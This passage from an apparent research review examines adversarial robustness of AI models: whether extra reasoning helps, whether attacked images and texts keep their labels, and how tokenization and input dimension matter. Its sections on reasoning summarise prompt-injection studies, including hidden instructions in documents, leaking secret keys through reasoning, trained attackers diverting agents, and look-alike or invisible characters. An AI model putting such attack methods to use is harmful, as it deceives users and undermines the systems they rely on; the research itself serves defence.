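The larger attack budget, 64/255, lets every pixel value move by up to a quarter of its full range. It is 32 times FARE's training budget and 8 times Delta2's. At that budget, only Delta2 benefited much from the added text. When McDonald and colleagues cut the budget to 16/255, FARE's gain rose from 2.5 steps to 8.4. They take this as evidence that reasoning helps more when attacked images are closer to the training data.

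This depends on how one measures the gain. Relative to its starting point, FARE improved by 37% at the larger budget and 45% at the smaller one, a small difference. The averages at the smaller budget are also uncertain by about seven steps either way. The ordinary LLaVA gained only about one step at either budget. Delta2's gain is more convincing, but two thirds of it came with the first copy of the sentence, which also introduces the instruction.

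A more basic problem with applying this result to reasoning models is that the sentence tells the model the right answer, and none of the three models reasons at length before replying. The experiment shows how well a model can use helpful text despite a corrupted image, which is related to reasoning but easier.

McDonald and colleagues also tested a true reasoning model, the 20-billion-parameter InternVL 3.5, on Attack-Bard. They forced it to reason for a set number of tokens, both with its original image encoder and after brief adversarial training of that encoder. Thousands of tokens of reasoning helped significantly only with the retrained encoder. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens of reasoning and gave the right label. The original model mentioned it four times, wrote that the snout was absent and gave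 the wrong label.

This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the two models differ only in their encoders. But initial robustness did not fully predict how much reasoning helped. The model was initially more accurate on attacked images with encoders trained with a budget of 4/255 than with encoders trained with larger budgets, but it gained less from reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the possible gain. These encoders also made the model less accurate on the original images.

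### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues judged only the model's final answer. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the attacker can also see the reasoning. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on text attacks, with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit, or added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish sooner.

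The results for final answers alone resembled those for o1. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the instructions hidden in documents when it used 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% when it used 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret key rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning did not help with openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

The trend reversed when they checked the reasoning itself for forbidden content. On the test with hidden instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If each token has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something forbidden, the chance that this happens within $L$ tokens is at least

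$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 0.01%, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The decline is partly a result of how they measured failure. They counted forbidden content anywhere in the reasoning as a failure, and adding more text can never remove it. Wu and colleagues point out that whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret key succeeds if it appears in the reasoning, but one who wants to change the final answer gains nothing if the model mentions the hidden instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it. Longer reasoning can therefore make answers safer and still leak more information.

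Some risks remain even when the reasoning is hidden. Some models can call outside services while they reason, so a harmful step may take effect before the final answer. In a simulation of this, the robustness of a Phi-4 reasoning model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. People in a public contest also extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini, succeeding at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

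### Tests on newer models

Reasoning still helped in 2026 tests on text, but the benefit depended on the attack. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on long inputs from which they had to infer the harmful intent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressed nine reasoning models to change their answers over several turns of conversation. Most did better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them.

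Extra reasoning helped much less against an attacker that had learned from earlier successes. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model by trial and error to write instructions that divert AI agents from their tasks. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The attacker was trained only against the medium setting, so retraining it against high effort might shrink the small drop further.

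Differences between models can be much larger than this. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of similar attacks on AI agents, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The small model may have had more suitable training, or it may have been worse at carrying out the attacker's instructions, as o1 was when it did very little reasoning.

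Extra computation may also help less if a model does not write it out in words. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that compress their reasoning into a few internal vectors. In the text models, misleading openings, especially ones with numbers, could change these vectors considerably. In the image models, the vectors changed little, but removing or replacing them often barely changed the answer, so their stability did not indicate useful reasoning. The paper suggests that written reasoning gives a model more chances to correct an early mistake.

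For images, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. As in Attack-Bard, they used transferred attacks with a budget of 16/255, but they counted an attack as successful only if the model's description matched a different picture chosen by the attacker. More reasoning did not consistently help. Against GPT-5.5, the attack success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort.

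The contrast between text and images is therefore less sharp in the newer tests than in the o1 experiments. Raising reasoning effort from low to high cut the success rate of Yin and colleagues' text attack by about 9% of its starting value, while o1-v's errors on attacked images fell by about 15%. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the two results, but much of the large improvement on text in the o1 experiments may have come from using attacks that were not adapted to reasoning models.

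## Whether a changed image or sentence keeps its meaning

An attack success rate is meaningful only if the original answer is still correct after the attack. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog to people, a model that answers "dog" has arguably made no mistake, but the benchmark records one. When several groups asked people to check attacked images and texts, a noticeable minority of the images no longer matched their original labels, and the share was far higher for some text attacks.

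### Why a pixel limit usually works

Guo and colleagues describe distance between images as a common surrogate for what people perceive. Limiting that distance works because it preserves strong contrasts. Suppose a dark horse with a pixel value of 60 stands on grass with a value of 140, and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8. The attacker can raise the horse to 68 and lower the grass to 132, which shrinks the gap from 80 to 64, so the outline is still clear. But if the horse's muzzle is only 12 steps lighter than the background, the attacker can make it 4 steps darker. This weakness with faint details probably matters most in tiny images, where a few pixels separate a horse from a dog.

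A large pixel distance is poor evidence that the label has changed. Brightening a whole photograph by 30 steps is almost four times the budget, yet people would still see the same horse. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) treats large label-preserving changes as a separate problem and calls it an open question whether models robust to small changes are also robust to these.

### People and attacked CIFAR-10 images

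Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption on their best classifier, which got 7,371 of the 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 test images right. GPT-4 and three members of the research team labelled the other 2,629, choosing from the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original versions of the same images.

On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. If they had also labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images, so its accuracy would be 85.31% on the same assumption.

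The human figure is close to the plateau in the fitted scaling law, but this may be partly luck. People would probably have mislabelled a few of the 7,371 images, so their true accuracy could be lower. They also made mistakes on the originals, where their accuracy was about 25 points higher but still only around 89%. Ordinary mistakes on hard pictures could therefore account for about 3 of the 9.5 points people lost.

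Bartoldson and colleagues also assessed each image individually, counting it as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the classifier. In the rest, no class was clear.

Without the invalid images, the classifier's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The estimate for people rises partly because the rule removes images that people got wrong.

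Attacks on robust classifiers seem especially likely to produce such images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily than images made with ordinary networks, which fooled people only when they had little time to look. A robust network relies less on faint patterns, so an attacker probably has to change the shapes that people use to recognize objects. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), for example, images of boats altered so that a network mistook them for cars gained wheel-like shapes.

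Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a similar effect with a defence he had helped to design. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, both within the 8/255 limit, and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the classifier that a picture of a house showed a road and that a picture of a sea showed a mountain. This was only a demonstration, since it used two images and gave people few labels to choose from.

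The same note reports a different way to inflate attack success. An earlier attack had cut the defence's accuracy to almost zero, but each round started from the already altered image instead of the original, so the changes could reach 160/255 over 20 rounds. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks partly like a dog after the weaker attack they use in adversarial training. A network trained on many such images labeled "horse" is learning from wrong labels.

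### Why no single distance works for text

Counting changed words cannot replace the pixel limit, as the examples below show. The second and third, which both fooled BERT, come from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020).

| Change | Words or tokens changed | Is the original label still right? |
|---|---|---|
| "This film is good" becomes "this film is not good" | 1 | No |
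| "Hardly memorable" becomes "just memorable" in a negative review | 1 | Doubtful |
| "Skip the film" becomes "skip the films" in a negative review | 1 | Yes |
| Ten random tokens follow two passwords, with an instruction to ignore them | 10 | Yes |

Many attacks instead compare sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. This catches some bad swaps, but *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can miss a changed fact, such as a different year.

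Even a perfect measure of meaning would not guarantee that an edited sentence keeps its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. In most tasks, it is more common for a sentence to lose some of its meaning but keep its label.

### People and synonym swaps

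Morris and colleagues tested the synonym-list attack TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the best ones. Both attacks had high reported success rates and were claimed to preserve meaning. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 successful examples and had ten crowd workers rate each one from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning.

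Morris and colleagues required a rating of 4, or "agree", for a changed text to count as keeping its meaning. Texts changed by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those changed by GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a film's description from "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

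They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules. They used human ratings to set new minimum similarities for words and whole sentences, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammar error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT. In the last two tasks, the model judges how one sentence relates to another, and people did not rate those texts.

| Task | Meaning score, original rules | Meaning score, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
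|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it alone raised the success rate back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two points. The search method mattered much less than the rules. On the review sentences, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time under the loose rules and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's.

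The strict rules also block harmless swaps, so these results do not mean that 70% or more of the original successes were invalid. For example, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which most readers would probably rate the same way, but the strict version found no successful attack on that review.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people a mix of unaltered short reviews and reviews altered by nine word-swap attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. People gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews.

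People labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, not significantly worse than for the originals. So although TextFooler often damages the meaning of a review, it usually leaves it recognisably positive or negative. People labelled 71.1% of BERT-Attack's texts correctly, but only 55.4% of those from BAE and another attack, CLARE, which is hardly better than guessing. All three use words proposed by a language model, which can propose "bad" in place of "good" because both often fit the same gap.

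In the earlier comparison of search methods, BAE did slightly better than TextFooler on AG News. That advantage may not be real if BAE also changes the correct label more often on news items.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between the number of changed words and whether people still gave the correct label. Changing more words only made readers more suspicious and the text less clear.

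There is also evidence that searching for errors favours invalid cases. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people kept the same sentiment label after a synonym swap in 85% of ordinary sentences, but in only 71% of sentences that an attack had picked out as vulnerable. People may often find sentences near a classifier's boundary ambiguous too. Poor word lists add to the problem. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that four common methods produce many invalid replacements, partly because they ignore which sense of a word the writer meant.

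### Newer checks on text

Recent attacks can still change a text's meaning. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report success rates above 99% for an attack that replaces or deletes words. In a shared task, human judges decided that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the sampled texts came from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier in a fact-checking task, where the attack had scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

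As with images, more robust text classifiers may force attackers to make changes that do more damage to the meaning. In four of the five tasks that Fazla and colleagues tested, the automatic similarity score was lower for attacks on the adversarially trained classifier than for attacks on BERT. On propaganda detection, it was 0.55 compared with 0.77 for BERT. The two classifiers also use different underlying models, so adversarial training may not be the only cause.

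Cen and colleagues studied language models that rewrite false claims to get them past a fact-checking model. One claim gave the wrong year for a film, and a rewrite corrected the year. The fact-checking model changed its verdict, which counts as a successful attack under the usual score. To exclude such cases, Cen and colleagues break each claim into small statements and check that the rewrite still implies all of them.

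In the most extreme case, the attacker removed or weakened details. It had 294 apparent successes on 375 claims (78.40%), but only one (0.27%) passed the automatic check. The check agreed with human judges on 87.5% of a separate sample, so the exact count is uncertain, but errors at that rate could not explain such a large drop.

*LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge whether attacked texts keep their label. For the attacks with published figures, it judged that 61% to 66% of film reviews and 76% to 82% of AG News texts did. GPT-4o also mislabelled about one in ten of the original texts. A model judge may also disagree with a human reader. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes a sports story with inserted business terms, which a person may still call sport if they recognise the baseball player Randy Johnson, but a model may not.

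Some rewrites keep the original meaning. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people compared false accounts of events with summaries of those events and found the adversarial rewrites as realistic as the originals. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) reports that at least 92% of 300 rewrites in a test of AI-text detectors stayed fluent and on topic, although a rewrite can stay on topic and still change the meaning.

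### Noticing a change and misreading the input

People can notice an adversarial change to an image and still label it correctly, though researchers often describe such changes as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. People spotted more than 80% of the altered photographs when the changes were as large as 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, but missed almost all of them when the limit was 1/255. The participants had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so people who weren't expecting an attack would probably notice fewer.

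Undefended models can fail even when people notice nothing. With a limit of 1/255, one ordinary bird classifier fell from 73.7% accuracy to 0.15%.

Whether readers notice a change in a text depends partly on how long the text is. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants thought a computer had altered 64% of BERT-Attack's texts, all of which had at most 50 words. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people compared original research papers with versions altered by the same attack and picked out the altered version only half the time, no better than guessing. The altered papers may still have changed in meaning, since a reader can easily miss one reversed claim in a long paper.

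The attacker's aim determines whether a change must go unnoticed or only preserve the meaning. Someone who wants to slip a false claim into a paper needs readers to miss the change, but a spammer can add a visibly strange string to an email as long as people still understand the offer.

### How invalid examples bend a scaling curve

Invalid examples lower a model's score, and they can also change the shape of a trend. Suppose that a share $q$ of attacked inputs no longer fit their original labels, and that a model is right on a share $r$ of the rest. If the model never gives the outdated label on the invalid inputs, then

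$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = (1-q)\,r$$

With $q$ at 10%, a perfect model scores 90%. Now imagine a series of models whose true error rate halves with every tenfold increase in parameters:

| Parameters | True error | Measured error | Factor by which measured error fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 46% | |
| 10 million | 20% | 28% | 1.64 |
| 100 million | 10% | 19% | 1.47 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 14.5% | 1.31 |
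| 10 billion | 2.5% | 12.3% | 1.18 |
| Perfect model | 0% | 10% | |

The models improve at a constant rate, but their measured error levels off at 10%. A curve fitted to the measured errors would have a floor that comes entirely from the labels. The plateau in the CIFAR-10 scaling law may partly have the same cause. Bartoldson and colleagues' human labels cannot correct the whole curve, because they cover attacks on only one classifier, and attacks on weaker classifiers probably produce fewer invalid images.

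If the share of invalid examples varies with model size, the trend can reverse. Suppose an attack changes "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". A small classifier that ignores the first word keeps its answer and counts as robust, while a larger one that uses the word may change its answer and count as fooled. If valid swaps fool the small model on 50% of texts and invalid ones add 10 percentage points, its measured attack success rate is 60%. If the large model's figures are 30% and 40%, its rate is 70%, so it looks less robust even though valid attacks fool it less often.

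Changes in meaning probably explain little of the uneven trend that Howe and colleagues found in language models, because appended tokens seldom change the correct answer. They are much more likely to distort comparisons of model size that use word swaps or free rewriting.

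## How tokenization changes the effect of small edits

Most language models split text into subword tokens. A reader may overlook a swapped letter or an invisible character, but either can change which tokens the model receives. Image classifiers have no such step, so tokenization could help explain why robustness differs between images and text.

### One misspelled word

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, developers start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. Each merge adds a token to the vocabulary and a rule to an ordered list. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the rules in that order. Common words usually become one token and rare words several.

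*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) lists how several tokenizers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". The table shows how six simplified merge rules could produce these same pieces.

| Rule | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |
| o + r | d · o · c · t · or | no change |
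| r + o | no change | d · o · c · t · ro |
| c + t | d · o · ct · or | d · o · ct · ro |
| d + o | do · ct · or | do · ct · ro |
| ct + or | do · ctor | no change |
| do + ctor | doctor | no change |

The typo removes the pair "or", so the last two rules never apply. The model then receives three embeddings instead of one, and the position of every later token increases by two.

When an edit splits a word into different tokens, their vectors may not resemble the original word's vector. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) found a cosine similarity of 0.21 between the embedding of "assignment" and those of its pieces, "assign" and "ment", where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For "import", split into "im" and "port", it was 0.13. Later layers can still combine the pieces, and a model trained on many examples of a typo may process it much like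 the correct word.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that replacing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changes 1.0 to 1.7. They also report a six- to tenfold difference between corrupting 10% of characters and 10% of words, but that comparison is less fair because corrupting 10% of characters affects about 41% of five-letter words. The number of changed tokens also doesn't fully measure harm, because a word edit shifts the model's internal representation about three times as much as a character edit that changes the same number of tokens.

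### An image patch moves in proportion

A vision transformer computes the embedding of an image patch directly from its pixel values. If $p$ is the list of values, and $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training, the embedding is $e = Wp + b$. When an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the pixels, the embedding becomes $e'$, and

$$e' - e = W\delta$$

Halving the change to an image's pixels halves the shift in its embedding. The effect of a typo in "doctor" can't be scaled down this way, because the tokenizer either still produces the token for "doctor" or produces different tokens.

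Gradient attacks on undefended image classifiers showed that a shift proportional to the edit can still cause many errors, so abrupt changes in tokens cannot be the basic cause of adversarial examples.

### Characters that readers cannot see

Some edits change the tokens without visibly changing the text. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied look-alike and invisible characters. The Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" look the same but have different codes. When the researchers put a Cyrillic "a" into "paypal", Google Translate translated it as the Russian word for "father".

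An invisible character that takes up no space on the screen can still break a word into unfamiliar pieces or become a token that stands for anything unknown. In one example, a model classified "Oh, what a fool I feel!" as contradicting "I am beyond proud" with 99.8% confidence. Adding a few invisible characters reduced that confidence to 0.3%.

These edits are the closest text equivalent of an imperceptible image perturbation. They are clearly small by human standards, because readers see the same words and the correct answer stays the same, but they can change the tokens a great deal.

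Developers can block many such edits by cleaning the text before tokenizing it. Altıntaş and colleagues tested questions written in decorative letters, such as circled or double-struck ones. A model with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts such letters to ordinary ones, lost 11% of its accuracy, while 13 models with other tokenizers lost 51% to 61%. But this conversion also prevents the model from distinguishing decorative letters from ordinary ones or reproducing them.

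Newer systems still have this problem. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise some look-alikes but miss others, so an attacker can choose the ones they miss. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), look-alike and invisible characters remained intact when sent by text message and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

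### Does size help with typing errors?

Chai and colleagues tested the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, two Mistral models and GPT-4 Turbo. They randomly inserted, deleted and replaced characters in exam questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks, with a 10% chance of each kind of edit. All the models lost accuracy, whatever their size. The larger models were better at related tasks such as unscrambling words. Llama 3's accuracy at identifying theorems written in the typesetting language LaTeX also rose from 41.5% with 8 billion parameters to 62.3% with 70 billion, but perhaps only because the larger model knew more mathematics.

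Later experiments give more detailed results by model size. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the same tokenizer and tested them on simple questions with typos, look-alike characters, unusual formatting and other variations. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, used real keyboard layouts to simulate typos in 12 languages. Tao and colleagues replaced characters at random and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 0.69.

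| Study | Edits | Parameters (billions) | Result, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altıntaş and colleagues | Mixed variations | 0.3, 1, 7 | 26%, 26%, 22% of accuracy lost |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma 3 | One typo per ten words | 1, 4, 12 | 9.9%, 5.7%, 3.7% of score lost |
| Zhao and colleagues, OLMo 2 | One typo per ten words | 1, 7, 13 | 9.5%, 7.9%, under 5% of score lost |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3 | One typo per ten words | 1.7, 4, 8 | 5.7%, 8.2%, 5.7% of score lost |
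| Tao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | 10% of characters replaced | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | Shifts of 0.31, 0.32, 0.35, 0.36, 0.36 |

Larger size clearly helped in two of the three model families Zhao and colleagues tested. Altıntaş and colleagues found that it helped little overall, with typing noise as the main exception. Next-token probabilities can shift without changing the answer, so the slight rise in Qwen2.5 does not show that larger models made more mistakes. Larger models may also make more confident predictions, which leaves more room for a shift.

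Familiarity with common typos may explain part of the benefit of size. Zhao and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on their keyboard slips and on cruder random errors. With seven typos per ten words, the model solved 38.8% of arithmetic problems with keyboard slips but only 12.0% with the cruder errors. The researchers suggest the model had seen similar slips in training. The keyboard method also doesn't change numbers, which probably matters in arithmetic. On a reading test, the gap was much smaller (61.9% versus 56.2%).

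Training on noisy text can help more reliably than size. Tao and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to classify AG News items, some with corrupted characters. When they replaced 30% of the characters in the test items, this model was 59% accurate, compared with 46% for one trained only on clean text. Chai and colleagues instead made the tokenizer randomly skip some merges during training, so that the model saw the same word split in several ways. Skipping 20% of merges often improved a Mistral model's results on spelling and letter-matching exercises, but the researchers did not test that model on typos.

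### Models that read bytes

A byte-level model doesn't split text into subwords, so "doctor" and "doctro" become the same six tokens with the last two swapped. The drawback is that token sequences are longer. Altıntaş and colleagues found that ByT5's byte-level tokenizer needs 4.4 tokens per English word, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for the other tokenizers. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models still tend to train less efficiently than subword models.

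*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute needed to process bytes by grouping them into patches of varying length. A small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch starts where the prediction is uncertain. A large transformer then processes the patches, while smaller networks work with the individual bytes. The model, BLT, performed about as well as a subword model trained with the same compute.

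They compared three models with 8 billion parameters on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how a situation continues. The noise was random.

| Text | Llama 3 tokenizer, 1 trillion training tokens | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion training tokens | BLT, same amount of text as the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 10% of characters removed | 53.8% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
| 20% of characters repeated | 57.0% | 61.5% | 66.6% |
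| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| Spaced-out capitals | 45.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of the five kinds of noise | 56.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |

Reading bytes helped, but so did training a subword model on 16 times as much text. On average, the two models were equally accurate on noisy text. This suggests that a subword model can learn to handle many unusual word splits if it sees enough of them.

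Other comparisons show how much of the damage from random character noise comes from subword splitting. On the HellaSwag test, the first model lost 22.2 points to noise and BLT lost 16.3, or 27% less. Tao and colleagues gave the character-level model CANINE and three subword models the same final training, then replaced 10% of the characters in a sentence-similarity test. CANINE kept 70% of its clean score and the subword models kept 53% on average, so CANINE's loss was 36% smaller. In English, Altıntaş and colleagues' ByT5-style model lost 14% of its accuracy to noise, compared with an average of 15% across all 14 models. On typos alone, it did slightly worse than average.

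Subword splitting therefore seems to account for at most about a third of the loss in these tests. The estimate is rough because CANINE and BLT also differ in design from the models they were compared with. In addition, Altıntaş and colleagues trained each model on the same number of tokens, so the ByT5-style model got less than a quarter as much text as the one with Llama 3.2's tokenizer.

Byte-level models take discrete inputs too. The byte for "a" has its own embedding, which may be far from the embedding for "b". BLT also looks up vectors for every run of three to eight bytes, so replacing one byte in the middle of a text changes 33 of these runs. The replacement can move the boundaries between patches as well.

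### Random typos and chosen edits

Resistance to random typos is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. A review of 200 letters has 5,000 possible single-letter replacements, 25 for each letter. Suppose five of them flip a classifier's label. A random typo then causes an error 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who tries all 5,000 always succeeds. If a larger model has one such replacement instead of five, its error rate on random typos falls by 80%, but the attacker still succeeds.

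Models that read text one character at a time are also vulnerable to small edits. Both HotFlip and the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used succeeded against character-level classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) describes similar attacks on character-level translation models. These attacks did more damage when the attacker could use the model's gradients.

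Boucher and colleagues also chose their edits, using an evolutionary search like GeneticAttack's, which needs only the model's outputs. One well-placed look-alike or invisible character could greatly reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to break most models. Pagnoni and colleagues tested BLT only on random noise, so its better scores do not show that it would resist edits chosen by such a search.

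### How much of the difference tokenization explains

Tokenization is part of the reason a small edit has a different effect in text than in an image. One wrong letter can turn a single token into several new ones. A model that reads bytes avoids this, but an attacker still cannot make the edit gradually smaller, as they could with a change to an image's pixels.

Tokenization probably explains little of the uneven scaling trend that Howe and colleagues found. Their attacks left the original words intact, so larger models had no altered words to interpret. But the attacks searched over subword tokens, and a search over bytes might produce a different trend. To find out, researchers would need to train byte-level and subword models of several sizes on the same text and attack both with equally strong searches.

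## Whether the number of input dimensions explains vulnerability

An attacker can adjust all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, but often only ten or so tokens of a text. Several researchers have argued that having more input dimensions is itself a cause of vulnerability, because with enough numbers to adjust, some combination of tiny changes will cause an error. If they are right, image classifiers would be more fragile than classifiers of short texts, however developers trained them. Making a model larger would also do little to improve its robustness, because larger models usually take the same inputs as smaller ones.

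### Many tiny changes add up

The simplest version of the argument uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Suppose a positive score means "horse". An attacker who may change each number by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the numbers with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the total drop is

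$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

With the usual limit of 8/255 and weights that all have size 0.01, changing one pixel value moves the score by only 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 in the direction that raises the score moves it by 0.96. If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. This factor is the square root of 3,072, so the advantage of chosen changes over random ones grows with the number of dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to attribute adversarial examples to near-linear behaviour. The effect is also consistent with the early finding that random noise has to be much stronger than an adversarial change to do similar damage.

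Extra dimensions don't always help the attacker. If every pixel in an image becomes a 2×2 block of the same colour, a linear classifier can split each old weight equally among the four copies. The score and the sum of the absolute weights stay the same, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before, even though it has four times as many inputs. More dimensions make a linear classifier more fragile only if it spreads its decision over many weak and separate clues.

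A linear text classifier adds one number for each word. An attacker who may replace $k$ words can change $k$ terms of the sum, whether the text has 50 words or 5,000. Each change can be large, because the attacker can pick the most misleading word in the vocabulary, but the effects do not add up over the whole input as they do when an attacker can change every pixel of an image. An attacker limited to $k$ pixels could also change only $k$ terms. So part of this contrast comes from the limits usually placed on attackers, not from the difference between pixels and words.

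### Rare errors close to almost every point

Modern classifiers are not linear, but a second argument applies to any classifier that makes a few mistakes. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this argument in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task with 500-dimensional inputs. A network had to tell whether a point was on the inner or outer of two concentric spheres, which had radii of 1 and 1.3.

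Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it then made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent still found errors. The researchers kept each attacked point on its original sphere, so its correct label could not change. The nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 from its random starting point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

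An error can be both rare and close because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. Almost all of the surface lies near the equator, whichever direction one calls north. The best a classifier can do is gather all its errors in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with a tiny share of the area reaches nearly to the equator. If the classifier misjudges a share $\mu$ of the sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about

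$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

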